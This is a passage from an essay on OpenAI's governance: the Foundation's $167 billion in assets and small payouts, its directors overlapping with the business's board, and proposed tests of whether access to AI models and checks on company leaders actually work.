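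At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its assets. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. That is still well under 1% of its assets at the end of 2025.

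On paper, the Foundation shares decisions as well as income, since it appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. But the 2025 arrangement put seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, on the business's board too, so they largely supervise themselves. One of the seven was due to leave the business's board within a year. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

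### What would settle the question

Much of the dispute is about facts that companies could publish. For each new model, a developer could report when its staff first used it, when an independent group could test it without restrictions, and when the public got it. OpenAI's argument for wide access would look much better if the gaps between those dates stayed short as AI took over more of the research. If the gaps widened from months to years, customers would be getting models that the company had surpassed long before.

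Control over decisions is harder to measure, because a check that nobody uses looks the same as one that doesn't work. The clearest evidence that a check works would be a case where OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trust or an outside auditor stopped something the company's leaders wanted, and the leaders failed to reverse it.

Researchers could also test whether access helps the weaker side. They could take several hundred disputes between tenants and landlords, give both sides the same AI in half of them, and let each side buy as much extra computing power as it could afford. If tenants won more often than in the other half, access would be spreading power as OpenAI predicts. If landlords won more often because they could run a hundred copies of the AI, equal access would be adding to their advantage.
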